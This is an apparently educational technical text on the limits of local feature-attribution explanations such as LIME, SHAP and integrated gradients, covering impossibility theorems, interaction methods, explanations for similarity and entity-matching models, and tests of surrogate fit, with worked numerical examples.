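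A smaller neighbourhood can help when the features are numbers and the model is smooth. For the product, the mixed difference over a square with sides of length h is h², so the unavoidable error is h²/4, which is 0.25 when h is 1 and 0.0025 when h is 0.1. Away from the origin, the changes in score shrink only in proportion to h, so the error becomes a smaller fraction of those changes as h decreases. However, the explanation then covers only very small steps. The neighbourhood can't be shrunk this way when the features are words, because the smallest possible step is deleting one word.

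Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that a faithful linear explanation may not exist if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input. They suggested measuring how well the explanation fits the model on perturbed copies of the input, showing the user the result, and perhaps using it to choose between kinds of surrogate. They left that choice to future work because linear surrogates had done well on the models they tested.

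### Features that the explanation does not include

A surrogate can fit perfectly and still leave out the reason for a prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". LIME's explanation of such a prediction depends on the baseline. If LIME replaces each patch with its own average colour, the picture stays sepia, so the score hardly changes and all the weights are close to zero.

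Suppose LIME greys out the patches instead, and the model's score is the share of the picture that is sepia. Each patch gets a weight equal to its share of the area. The surrogate reproduces every score exactly, so R² is 1, but the largest patches get the largest weights. If one of these is the sky, a user might conclude that the model detects sky.

An interaction lowers R², which gives some warning of the problem, but a missing feature may not. Adding the feature fixes this, for example with a switch that removes the colour tint from the whole picture, but someone has to suspect the tint first. Word order can be missed in the same way, because deleting words from "dog bites man" never produces "man bites dog".

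### The impossibility theorems

An attribution can mislead even about a model with no interactions and no missing features. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether someone who sees only an attribution can tell how the model responds when one feature changes within a set distance of its current value. Their main theorem applies to attribution methods with two properties:

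- **Completeness.** As with integrated gradients, the attributions add up to the input's score minus the baseline's, which may be an average over many inputs.
- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.

Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. The theorem also requires the baseline to include some values outside the neighbourhood of interest, and the set of possible models to include functions that follow any chosen curve inside the neighbourhood and straight lines outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this second requirement.

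Under these conditions, no rule based on the attribution is guaranteed to beat tossing a weighted coin. Suppose a rule labels each model whose score rises with the feature as "rising" at least 80% of the time. Then the rule also gives that label at least 80% of the time to some model whose score falls with the feature.

The proof needs only one feature. Completeness makes that feature's attribution equal to the score at the input minus the average score over the baseline. For any fixed behaviour near the input, we can change the slope of the line outside the neighbourhood until the baseline average gives the attribution we want. In the table, the input is 1, the baseline is 0, the neighbourhood runs from 0.8 to 1.2, and straight lines connect the scores.

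| Model | Score at 0 | At 0.8 | At 1 | At 1.2 | Gradient at 1 | Attribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rising | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Flat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Falling | 1 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 | −1 | 0 |

All three models have an attribution of zero, so the attribution can't be used to tell them apart. With more features, the same construction works for each one separately because of linearity. The "no free lunch" theorem in the previous section guaranteed only that a bad neighbourhood exists somewhere, but this failure occurs around the input itself.

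Plain gradients are outside the theorem because they do not depend on a baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can always be used to determine whether the score is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature. LIME is not complete in general, so the theorem does not cover it either, but it can have the same problem when it uses masks and a fixed replacement. For a sum of single-feature functions, LIME's weight for a feature is the same difference between the function's values at the input and at the replacement, so LIME would also give all three models in the table a weight of zero.

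The theorem is about the worst case, and a trained network may be much less extreme than the models in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the problem also occurs in less contrived models. One is a calculation for the simple family axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn from a bell curve. At x = 1, with suitable baselines, a complete and linear attribution has a different sign from the slope in more than a quarter of cases.

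The other is a set of experiments from 2022 on five tables and three image collections, with ten small networks for each. They asked whether raising a feature would increase the score more than lowering it, and whether the score was unusually sensitive to the feature. The changes went up to 10% of the feature's range in each direction. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables but were also close to guessing on images. (The LIME in this experiment used bell-curve noise around the input instead of masks, so it behaved like an averaged gradient.)

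A study of cancer trials interpreted Shapley values near zero, the kind of credit SHAP computes, as evidence that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. According to Bilodeau and colleagues, that conclusion does not follow in general from near-zero values.

They recommend defining the question precisely and querying the model directly. If the model's slope has a known limit L, then n random queries within a distance d of the input detect a change of at least ε in the score with probability 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Ld))ⁿ. For L = 1, d = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give a 92% chance of detection. But the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, and a 90% chance takes about 20,000 queries for ten pixels.

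Another response is to design methods without the two properties. *Prospector Heads* (2024) does this by training a separate component to score parts of the input, and its scores do not have to add up to the prediction. The theorem therefore does not apply to the method, but this does not show that the method answers such questions correctly.

Later work makes it doubtful that any method can avoid this problem without further assumptions. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) start with the set of functions the model could be. They call an explanation informative if learning it along with the score leaves a less complex set, where complexity means the ability to fit random labels. By this definition, gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function. SHAP is uninformative if the model could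 be any decision tree, but becomes informative if the tree is known to be shallow.

Günther and colleagues therefore propose that developers disclose how simple or smooth their model is, or guarantee that an explanation holds for a whole region. They doubt that local explanations could satisfy Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, on the right to an explanation, without such additions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* likewise argues that every attribution method makes assumptions, which users should report with every ranking or heatmap.

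### Adding terms for pairs

The direct way to capture interactions is to add terms to the surrogate. For two features, adding w₁₂z₁z₂ lets the surrogate match all four corners, with w₁₂ equal to δ. The other weights then change meaning. For example, w₁ becomes the effect of feature 1 when feature 2 is off.

An input with 1,000 features has 499,500 pairs, though, and no one can read that many weights. Estimating them also takes far more copies than LIME usually draws. Pairs may not be enough, either. If the score is 1 when an odd number of three features are on and 0 otherwise, the best fit that counts every on/off combination equally gives every single feature and every pair a weight of zero. Including all triples of the 1,000 features would add another 166 million terms.

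Konstantinov and Utkin (2021), in *Attention-like feature explanation for tabular data*, train a few small neural networks for each feature and multiply the outputs of different features, which takes less computation than training a separate network for every pair. The system learns from the whole dataset once and can then explain new inputs without retraining. But it does not reduce the number of possible pairs a user might have to examine.

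For gradient methods, the counterpart is the second derivative ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂, the rate at which the effect of one feature changes with the other. For the product x₁x₂ it is 1 everywhere, including at the origin, where the gradient is zero. For a ReLU network it is zero wherever it exists, because the network is piecewise linear. Users therefore have to replace each ReLU with a smooth curve, which changes the model slightly.

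Integrated Hessians applies integrated gradients twice, first to the score and then to each feature's attribution. For the product at (1, 1), with a zero baseline, this splits each feature's share of 0.5 into 0.25 for the feature itself and 0.25 for its interaction with the other. For (x₁² + x₂²)/2, the interaction is zero, so the method distinguishes the two functions that looked identical above. It still produces a number for every pair of features, and these numbers all depend on the baseline.

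Shapley interaction indices extend SHAP to groups of features. The basic version for a pair averages the mixed difference over different selections of the other features. An exact calculation needs a score for every mask, or over a million scores for 20 features. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit of existing methods at about 20 features.

### Searching for the few interactions that matter

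Kang and colleagues give the example of a film review containing the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that give each word its own weight assign positive weights to "never" and "fails", although neither word is positive by itself. Masking only "never" turns the model's prediction negative.

Their method can handle about 1,000 features because it does not list every interaction. It writes the model's scores as a sum with one coefficient for each group of features. Each coefficient is multiplied by +1 or −1, and the sign flips whenever the mask switches one member of the group. With two features, the coefficient for the pair is δ/4, which is the part that a linear surrogate misses.

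Language models seem to have only a few large coefficients, and SPEX finds them in three steps:

1. It chooses masks in a regular pattern that merges the unknown coefficients into a few hundred sums. Because large coefficients are rare, many of these sums contain only one.
2. It queries the model again with shifted masks. A shift changes the sign of a coefficient according to which features are in its group, so the signs identify the group. An error-correcting code, like those used in digital communication, makes this work despite noise.
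3. It uses the coefficients found so far to untangle the remaining sums, and repeats the search.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and two question-answering tasks by predicting the model's output for 10,000 random masks per input. SPEX reproduced the outputs up to 20% more faithfully than methods that assign one weight to each feature. For questions that require facts from several articles, the interactions it found also matched the sentences that people marked as necessary.

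The drawback is that this takes about 20,000 queries for an input with 100 features. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of queries by a factor of about ten. They noticed that when a group of features has a large coefficient, the smaller groups inside it usually do too. In a sample of film reviews and captioned images, this held for over 80% of the subgroups with one fewer member. Decision trees are good at finding such nested patterns, so ProxySPEX fits an ensemble of them to the model's outputs on masked inputs and extracts the coefficients from the trees.

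Across four datasets, the ProxySPEX surrogate was about 15% to 25% more faithful than a Lasso with one weight per feature. As Butler and colleagues added more masks, the Lasso stopped improving while ProxySPEX continued to improve, as expected from the mixed difference. Removing the features that ProxySPEX ranked most influential changed the output over 20% more than removing those the Lasso ranked most influential.

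However, matching the trees' fidelity took about 200 coefficients, and showing a user only the top ten loses some of the gain. Exclusive-or is also difficult for this method, because the pair of features has a large coefficient but neither feature has one alone. A tree built by choosing the most useful first split has no basis for preferring either feature.

### Trees, rules and groups

The surrogate can also be a single decision tree. Sokol and colleagues point out that the explanation then consists of logical conditions instead of weights. A two-level tree can represent AND and exclusive-or exactly, but trees are much worse at representing sums. If ten binary features each add a different amount, there can be 1,024 different totals, and the tree needs a leaf for each one.

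Anchors, the rules mentioned among LIME's variants, have two measures of quality. Precision is the share of inputs satisfying the rule that get the same prediction as the input being explained, and coverage is the share of all inputs that satisfy the rule. A rule with many conditions may be very precise but apply to almost no other inputs. Anchors explain the predicted class, not the size of the score. Günther and colleagues prove that anchors are uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth.

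*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) changes the model so that its prediction is a sum with one term for each group of features. The paper first proves that when the true score is the sum of two overlapping products, any sum with one term per feature has a lower bound on its total error over all subsets of the features. In the paper's calculations, this bound grows exponentially with the number of features.

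With 12 features, setting every weight to zero gives a total error of 32 over 4,096 subsets. The average error is less than 0.01 because a long product is almost always zero. But the largest error, 2, occurs when all the features are present, which is the input that a local explanation is supposed to describe. With one group for each product, the error is zero for every subset.

The Sum-of-Parts model learns up to 20 groups for each input, each containing a fifth of the features. The original network scores every group separately, and a second component sets the weight of each score. You et al. report better accuracy than earlier models of this kind on images and text. For comparison, they kept only the top fifth of the patches chosen by LIME, which raised the image classifier's error rate from 9.7% to 32.7%. The network can still combine the features within a group in any way, but the explanation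 gives only the group's total, so it doesn't show how those features interact.

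## Explaining comparisons and differences between two inputs

When a model scores each input separately, a user may ask why two inputs got different scores, such as two loan applicants with similar files. A short list of weights can account exactly for that difference if the weights are calculated over the whole path from one input to the other. A comparison model instead scores how well two items match, as a search engine does with a query and a document. For most comparison models, no weighted sum of the two items' features can account exactly for the match score.

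### Why two inputs got different scores

A local linear explanation at x predicts how much the score changes between x and any other input x′. If the weights are w, the predicted change is w·(x′ − x), the sum of each weight times the change in its feature. The prediction is accurate if the model is nearly linear between the two inputs, but otherwise it can be far off.

For f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, the inputs (1, 1) and (3, 2) have scores of 1 and 6, a difference of 5. The gradient is (1, 1) at the first input and (2, 3) at the second. The tangent at (1, 1) predicts a difference of 1·2 + 1·1 = 3, and the tangent at (3, 2) predicts 2·2 + 3·1 = 7.

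Integrated gradients gets the total right if one of the two inputs serves as the baseline. On the straight line from (1, 1) to (3, 2), x₂ averages 1.5 and x₁ averages 2, so the shares are 1.5·2 = 3 for x₁ and 2·1 = 2 for x₂. Changing one feature at a time also gives the right total, because the intermediate score cancels. But the shares depend on which feature changes first:

| Method | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ | Total |
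| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tangent at (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Tangent at (3, 2) | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Straight line between the inputs | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| x₁ changes first | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| x₂ changes first | 4 | 1 | 5 |

Changing only x₁ raises the score by 2, and changing only x₂ raises it by 1. The remaining 2 appears only when both change, and equals the mixed difference over the four combinations of old and new values, 6 − 3 − 2 + 1. Changing the features one at a time gives all of this joint effect to the feature that changes last, while changing them together along the straight line divides it evenly. Nothing in the model makes one division more correct than another. With only a few features, users can avoid the choice by reporting the joint effect separately, here as 2 + 1 + 2.

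The intermediate inputs can also be implausible. Suppose one applicant is 25 with 3 years of work experience and the other is 60 with 35 years. Changing the experience first creates a 25-year-old who has worked for 35 years. The midpoint of the straight line between them is an applicant of about 42 with 19 years of experience, which is much more plausible. But the line has no meaningful midpoint for a category such as marital status.

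### Subtracting two explanations

If two inputs' attributions come from a complete method with the same baseline, subtracting one set from the other gives the correct total difference in score, because the baseline's score cancels. But the subtraction can credit a feature that has the same value in both inputs. For the product x₁x₂, going from (1, 2) to (3, 2) raises the score from 2 to 6, and only x₁ changes. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives the attributions (1, 1) and (3, 3), so subtracting them credits each feature with 2. Integrating the gradient along the straight line from (1, 2) to (3, 2) instead credits x₁ with all 4.

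With LIME, even the total can be wrong. For photographs, subtracting one explanation from the other is meaningless because LIME divides each photograph into its own patches. The seventeenth patch may be part of a dog in one photograph and a piece of sky in the other.

The columns of a table do correspond between inputs, but LIME's bins cause a different problem. A weight compares the row's own bin with all the others, so two rows' weights for the same column may describe different comparisons. In the earlier example of f(x) = x with four bins, the inputs 1 and 4 both have a weight of 3.33, although their scores differ by 3. The inputs −1 and 1 fall in neighbouring bins, and their weights differ by 6.67, but their scores differ by only 2.

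The word "bad" can have one weight in "bad film" and another in "not bad film", so subtracting one explanation's weights from the other's mixes the effect of a word with the effect of its surroundings. LIME's explanations also list only a few features, and a feature missing from one list would count as having zero weight.

For tables, it is better to run LIME once, replacing values in one row with values from the other. A mask records which row each value comes from. In the product example, the four possible copies have scores of 1, 3, 2 and 6, and an equal-weight fit gives x₁ a weight of 3 and x₂ a weight of 2. These weights add up to the true difference of 5, but with more features they may not. For example, if a score rises from 0 to 1 only when three features have all changed, each gets a weight of 0.25, for a total of 0.75. SHAP's credits always add up to the difference if the other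 row supplies the missing values, so they are safer for this purpose.

### Which comparisons a weighted sum can express

A comparison model computes f(a, b) from two items a and b. Some comparisons are linear. If f is the difference in price between two flats, and each price is a weighted sum of the flat's features, then a's features have weights +w and b's have −w. Many ranking models similarly give each item its own score s and output s(a) − s(b), so a's effect doesn't depend on b, even if s is complicated. When such a model turns the difference into a probability with the logistic function, users can explain the log-odds, which equal the original difference.

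No function of the form u(a) + v(b) can express equality, distance or match between a and b, however complicated u and v are. This includes a weighted sum, which is the simplest function of this form.

The smallest example is the negation of exclusive-or, which scores two bits 1 if they are the same and 0 if they differ. Its mixed difference is 2, and an equal-weight fit again gives both bits a weight of zero and outputs 0.5 for every pair. No weighted sum g can put matches above a cut-off and mismatches below it, because g(1,1) + g(0,0) would have to be larger than g(1,0) + g(0,1), and the two totals are always equal. The fit is no more informative when the inputs have more possible values. If a and b can each be any of 1,000 brands and all pairs count equally, the best fit outputs 0.001 for every pair.

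Search shows the same limit in another way. Let a be a query, b and b′ two documents, and

g(a, b) = w₀ + w_a·a + w_b·b

Then g(a, b) − g(a, b′) = w_b·(b − b′). The query a cancels out, so g ranks the documents in the same order for every query.

A tangent can still be accurate for tiny changes to one particular pair without contradicting either proof. For example, the squared distance f(a, b) = (a − b)² has a score of 4 and a gradient of (4, −4) at (3, 1). Raising b to 1.1 gives a true score of 3.61, and the tangent predicts 3.6. But someone who asks why two items differ will want to know what would make them equal. At (3, 3), the tangent predicts 4 − 4·2 = −4, but the true score is 0 and a squared distance can't be negative. The gradient at (3, 3) is (0, 0), so a saliency map of a perfect match is blank.

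Completeness doesn't make the attributions easier to interpret. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients divides the score of 4 at (3, 1) into 6 for a and −2 for b. At (13, 11), where the two items are just as far apart and the score is still 4, it gives 26 and −22.

### Matching records

Companies often need to know whether two database records describe the same thing. *LEMON* (Barlaug, 2021) gives the example of two shop listings for an iPod case. Both have the brand "belkin" and nearly the same title, but the model numbers end in 01 and 02, the prices are $47.88 and $12.49, and the only definite difference is the colour. A matcher is a model that takes two such records and returns a score between 0 and 1.

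The simplest way to apply LIME is to treat all the words in both records as features and delete some at random. Suppose a matcher gives a pair a score of 0.9 if "belkin" is in both records, 0.3 if it is in only one, and 0.6 if it is in neither, because there is no brand to compare. A linear fit that counts these cases equally gives each "belkin" a weight of only 0.15, although deleting just one of them lowers the score by 0.6.

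LIME and gradient saliency also explain non-matches poorly. If two records have little in common and the score is already close to zero, deleting another word hardly changes it, so every LIME weight is small. Gradients are small too, because the score is nearly flat there. This problem is common because most pairs of records are non-matches.

Mojito, a 2019 adaptation of LIME, explains models that predict whether two records match. One version deletes words, and another copies a whole field, such as the title, from one record into the other. Copying can raise a low score, so it can show what would have made the records match. But Barlaug points out that copying whole fields is too coarse when the fields contain long texts, and that users have to interpret two different kinds of explanation.

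Baraldi, Del Buono and colleagues introduced Landmark in *Using Landmarks for Explaining Entity Matching Models*. It produces two explanations per pair, each of which varies one record and keeps the other fixed. For non-matches, Landmark first appends the fixed record's text to each field of the varied record, then deletes words as usual. It always puts the added words at the end, so an added brand name comes last even though many product titles start with the brand. This is a drawback when the matcher is sensitive to word order.

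### What fixing one record recovers and loses

For the "belkin" matcher, fixing one record correctly shows how the score depends on the words in the other. With the second record unchanged, deleting "belkin" from the first lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.3, so the word's weight is 0.6. The proof about search rankings no longer applies, because a document's weights can now differ from query to query.

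The weight of 0.6 doesn't show which word in the other record the model matched with "belkin". That's easy to guess here, but not when the records use different words for the same thing. The two explanations also can't be combined. Each gives "belkin" a weight of 0.6, which suggests that deleting the word from both records would lower the score by 1.2, but the score falls by only 0.3.

LEMON keeps Landmark's separate explanations and adds two steps. The first deals with non-matches by giving each word three possible states instead of two. The word can be present, absent, or copied into the other record at the position where it raises the score most. LEMON tries a limited number of random positions to find a good one. The surrogate then has two numbers per word:

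- The attribution is the expected drop in score if the word is deleted.
- The attribution potential is the expected rise if the other record matched the word better.

Barlaug gives an example in which one listing is for a blue "Pro" phone and the other mentions neither "Pro" nor a colour. Deleting "Blue" might barely change the prediction, but copying "Pro" and "Blue" into the other listing makes a match more likely.

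LEMON's other step sets how many words make up a feature. Two song records may match on title, artist and album, so no single word matters much. LEMON starts with single words and doubles the group size until changing the groups with the largest effects reverses the matcher's decision, both in the surrogate's prediction and in the matcher's actual output. LEMON needs more queries than LIME, but an explanation usually still takes only a few seconds.

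Barlaug tested whether these explanations help people by showing LIME explanations to half of a group of 100 laypeople and LEMON explanations to the other half. Each person saw one match and one non-match from each of 13 datasets. For each pair, they suggested the smallest change they thought would reverse the decision of a small language model trained to match records. The table shows how often the suggested changes reversed the decision.

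| Pairs | LIME | LEMON |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matches | 54% | 64% |
| Non-matches | 15% | 49% |

The test is more informative than asking people whether they like an explanation, because it has an objective answer. The LIME version in these experiments also held one record fixed, so the improvement comes from LEMON's other steps. In simulations where a program chose the changes, removing the attribution potential made explanations of non-matches much worse but hardly affected matches. Long records remained difficult. For company descriptions, people who saw LEMON's explanations succeeded with only 29% of matches and 35% of non-matches.

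The weights also predict changes in the score only roughly. Barlaug changed up to three features at random and compared the new score with the score the explanation predicted. For LIME and LEMON, the average error was usually between a quarter and three quarters of the predicted change. SHAP, Landmark and integrated gradients often had errors larger than the predicted change. Explaining both records jointly made LEMON's error only slightly larger for matches (0.47 instead of 0.44 with the language model), probably because its copies lose few words at a time, so both words in a matching pair rarely disappear together.

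Another option is to change the features. *Interpretable Entity Matching with WYM* (Baraldi, Del Buono and colleagues) describes a matcher whose features are pairs of similar terms, one from each record, and the terms left unpaired. "Belkin in both records" is then a single feature, and a weighted sum can give it a positive weight. However, the method that forms the pairs now does part of the comparison, and the weights do not explain why it paired two terms.

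### Attributing a similarity to pairs of features

Many comparison models use an encoder, a network that turns an item into an embedding. The similarity score is the dot product of two embeddings, the sum of their entry-by-entry products. Often each embedding is first scaled to length 1, which makes the score the cosine similarity. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2020) starts with a linear encoder, where the score is exactly a sum of terms that each multiply a feature of one item by a feature of the other. The natural explanation is therefore a table with one number for each pair of features.

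As a made-up example, let the embedding of a phrase be the sum of its word vectors, with "red" and "scarlet" both at (1, 0), "shoes" at (0, 2) and "boots" at (0, 1). "Red shoes" then has the embedding (1, 2), "scarlet boots" has (1, 1), and their similarity is 3. The dot products of the individual words divide it up:

| | scarlet | boots | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| red | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| shoes | 0 | 2 | 2 |
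| Total | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Explaining one phrase at a time gives only the totals in the table's margins, which would be the same if "red" had matched "boots" with a score of 1 and "shoes" had matched both words with a score of 1 each. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) describes the general relationship between first-order and second-order attributions. A second-order attribution is the result of applying an attribution method to the output of another attribution. The first-order values can be recovered from the second-order ones, but not the reverse, as the table shows.

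The 2025 survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* concludes that first-order methods are insufficient for explaining similarity models and that second-order methods are necessary. This is true if users want to know which parts of one text matched which parts of the other. First-order scores for each word are enough if users only want to know which words of one text matter while the other text stays fixed.

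For deep networks, Eberle and colleagues developed BiLRP, which runs layer-wise relevance propagation separately for every entry of both embeddings. To score a pair of features, one from each input, it multiplies their relevance scores for each entry and adds up the products. Embeddings with 100 entries take 200 backward passes, however many pairs of pixels there are.

One test of BiLRP used a task with a known answer. A network learned to count the matches between two sequences of six digits, so a correct explanation should link only the matching digits. A simple method that multiplied the input values could not tell matching digits from the others. A second-order counterpart of gradient × input did much better but added some spurious negative values, which BiLRP reduced considerably.

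BiLRP found some surprising matches when applied to a standard image network. In one pair of photographs, it linked a horse's muzzle to a sheep's head. In two pairs of historical illustrations, one picture was a rotated version of the other. BiLRP attributed most of their high similarity to parts at the centre and the border that had not rotated, although the similarity alone had suggested that the network recognised rotated shapes. *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (2024) adapts the method to current language encoders.

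### Integrated gradients for two inputs

Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, extend integrated gradients to pairs. They begin with a mixed difference in which each item is either itself or an uninformative reference r, such as a row of padding tokens:

f(a, b) − f(r, b) − f(a, r) + f(r, r)

If every score that involves a reference is zero, this is just f(a, b). Integrating the second derivative of f along both lines, from r to a and from r to b, gives the same quantity. The encoder processes the two items separately, so the double integral splits into two single ones. For feature i of a and feature j of b, the attribution is

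Aᵢⱼ = (aᵢ − rᵢ) · (bⱼ − rⱼ) · Σₖ Jᵃₖᵢ Jᵇₖⱼ

Here Jᵃₖᵢ is the average rate at which entry k of the embedding changes with feature i along the line to a, and Jᵇ is the same for b. Summing the entries for each token gives a table like the one for the shoes, and the table's total is the similarity score. In one example, the method links "not" and "good" in one sentence to "bad" in the other.

Comparing any input with a reference has to give a score of zero, which is not automatic. For the squared distance at (3, 1) with references of 0, the pair's attribution is the mixed difference, 4 − 1 − 9 + 0 = −6, and the remaining 10 belongs to the two items individually. Möller and colleagues make the reference scores zero by subtracting the reference's embedding from every embedding and replacing cosine similarity with the dot product. The model then needs further training, so the method explains a modified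 model. The best modified model did slightly worse on a standard test of sentence similarity, with a correlation of 85.9 against 87.6 for its unmodified counterpart.

A short list of top pairs can also be unreliable. Across 1,000 sentence pairs, the strongest 5% of token pairs added up to 77% of the score on average, with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points. The spread was this large because large positive and negative values often cancel. Reducing the standard deviation below 5 points required including at least 78% of the token pairs.

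### Captions and images

CLIP, a widely used family of models, scores how well a caption fits a picture, using one encoder for images and another for text. In *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024) apply the same derivation to CLIP without modifying the model. They use a black image and padding tokens as references and accept that the attributions add up to the score only approximately.

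The main test checks whether the image patch with the highest attribution for an object mentioned in a caption lies inside a box that people drew around that object. For OpenAI's CLIP model on a collection of everyday photographs, the new method passed in 79.0% of cases. A simpler gradient method reached 54.6%, and InteractionLIME, which fits a surrogate with products of words and patches, reached 34.9%. InteractionLIME did much better at finding the important words in captions, matching or beating the new method in several tests.

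A low score in this test can also come from the model. If CLIP recognises a tennis racket partly by the court, a correct explanation should highlight the court. About half of the clear failures involved scenes such as bathrooms and offices, whose objects usually appear together.

When an image contained two objects that the caption mentioned, the attribution between a word and its own object was positive in 97.1% of cases. The attribution between a word and the other object was negative in 65.6% of cases, so a mismatch often counts as evidence against the caption. Weights for the image alone cannot show this, because they give each patch a single number regardless of the word.

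In *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) measured how serious this limitation is. They combined four photographs into one image and wrote captions naming one to four of the photographed objects. Their score is the share of total absolute attribution that is correct, meaning positive between a word and the photograph of the object it names, and negative between that word and the other photographs. Random attributions score 0.25.

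| Method | One object | Two objects | Four objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-ECLIP, a saliency method | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Moeller and colleagues' pair attributions | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP, a surrogate with pairs | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

With four objects, the saliency method is barely better than chance. A patch it marks as important counts as correct for one word and wrong for the other three.

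FIxLIP, Baniecki and colleagues' method, fits a surrogate to randomly masked images and captions, as LIME does, but with a weight for every pair of features as well as for each feature. Users set the probability that each patch or word stays in place, and a high probability keeps the masked copies close to realistic inputs. Because the two encoders work separately, FIxLIP can encode 1,000 masked images and 1,000 masked captions once each, then score all one million combinations with little extra computation. This shortcut does not work for models that process both inputs together. Moeller and colleagues' derivation also requires separate encoders.

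The ranking of the two pair methods depends on the test. When Baniecki and colleagues deleted or restored patches and words according to each explanation, FIxLIP did well and Moeller and colleagues' method did poorly. Baniecki's group thinks the latter did poorly because it includes only pairs between the caption and the image, leaving out single features and pairs within either one.

The explanations also revealed a match made for the wrong reason. In one example, the word "doll" in the caption was linked most strongly to an image patch containing the word "dollar". A saliency map could have highlighted the same patch without showing that the word "doll" was responsible.

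The number of pairs is still a practical problem. An image with 196 patches and a caption with 30 tokens have 25,425 pairs, so for large inputs FIxLIP first selects the 72 strongest features and fits only the 2,556 pairs among them. Even a complete table of pairs simplifies some matches. For example, the link between "not good" and "bad" depends on all three words together, but a table of pairs has to divide it between the pair "not" and "bad" and the pair "good" and "bad".

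## Checking an explanation before relying on it

LIME returns a list of weights even when its surrogate fits badly, and some saliency maps look convincing even for a network with random parameters. Users therefore need to test an explanation before acting on it. The easiest tests check whether the surrogate matches the model and whether a second run gives the same result, and both need only query access. The other tests take more work, and an explanation can pass any of the tests and still be misleading.

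### Fit

To check the fit, take copies of the input, compare the model's scores with the surrogate's outputs, and compute the weighted R²:

R² = 1 − Σ π(z)·(f(x_z) − g(z))² / Σ π(z)·(f(x_z) − f̄)²

Here f̄ is the weighted average of the model's scores. The LIME package reports this number for the same copies it used to fit the surrogate. With 50 copies and 72 patches, a surrogate can match every score without having learned anything, so it is safer to draw fresh copies for the check. With thousands of copies, using fresh ones makes little difference. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) fitted surrogates to 5,000 copies per input for models trained on 16 tables of data, and the average error on fresh copies stayed within 0.005 of the original error.

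A low R² usually means that the features interact or that the explanation leaves out something important, but it is harmless if the score hardly changes from copy to copy. If every copy scores between 0.700 and 0.702, the surrogate can have an R² of zero and still be accurate to within 0.002. It is therefore worth reporting the typical error in units of the score too. For "not bad film", the equal-weight surrogate had an R² of 0.4 and was off by 0.15 on every copy, which is a lot for a score between 0 and 1.

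Users should also compare the surrogate with the model at the input itself, because that is the prediction they want to explain. For the film review, the surrogate gave 0.55 instead of 0.7, again a gap of 0.15. Koriche and colleagues measured this gap for ten inputs from each of their 16 datasets, with five features per explanation. LIME's surrogate differed from the model in all 160 cases. The average gap per dataset ranged from 0.026 to 0.783, for model outputs between −1 and 1.

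In 7 of the 80 classification cases, the gap was larger than 1. The labels −1 and 1 are two apart, so such a gap can be smaller than the distance between the classes, although the paper describes it as larger. It is still a serious failure, because if the model outputs 1 and the surrogate is more than 1 too low, the surrogate's output is negative and indicates the wrong class.

Koriche and colleagues propose fitting the surrogate so that it matches the model exactly at the input, which they call anchoring. They also use a second measure of quality, the relevance error, which considers only the copies for which the surrogate gives the same output as for the original. Someone who trusts the explanation would expect the model to treat these copies like the original too. For a classifier, the relevance error is the share of these copies that the model labels differently from the original. The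 table compares LIME with the anchored surrogate on four of the datasets, using fresh copies.

| Dataset | Fit error, LIME | Fit error, anchored | Relevance error, LIME | Relevance error, anchored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credit Approval | 0.108 | 0.107 | 0.043 | 0.007 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.095 | 0.106 | 0.137 | 0.070 |
| Nomao | 0.190 | 0.227 | 0.405 | 0.225 |
| Medical Charges | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

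LIME often has the better average fit because it doesn't have to match the model at the input. Its relevance error was higher than the anchored surrogate's on 15 of the 16 datasets, with a median ratio of 1.3, and equal on the other. Results varied a lot between inputs from the same dataset, but the direction was consistent. Drawing more copies did not help LIME. On the four datasets where Koriche and colleagues varied the number of copies, the anchored surrogate had a lower relevance error with 100 copies than LIME had with 100,000.

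Anchoring can make individual weights less accurate, though, as the film review shows. If we require the equal-weight surrogate to output 0.7 for the full review, the best weights change from +0.2, −0.1 and +0.1 to +0.275, −0.025 and +0.175, and R² falls from 0.4 to 0.25. The weight on "film" is now wrong, because deleting "film" always lowers the score by exactly 0.1, which matches its weight in the ordinary fit. Anchoring makes the surrogate match the model on the full review by spreading part of the missing interaction over all three words, including "film", which is not involved in the interaction.

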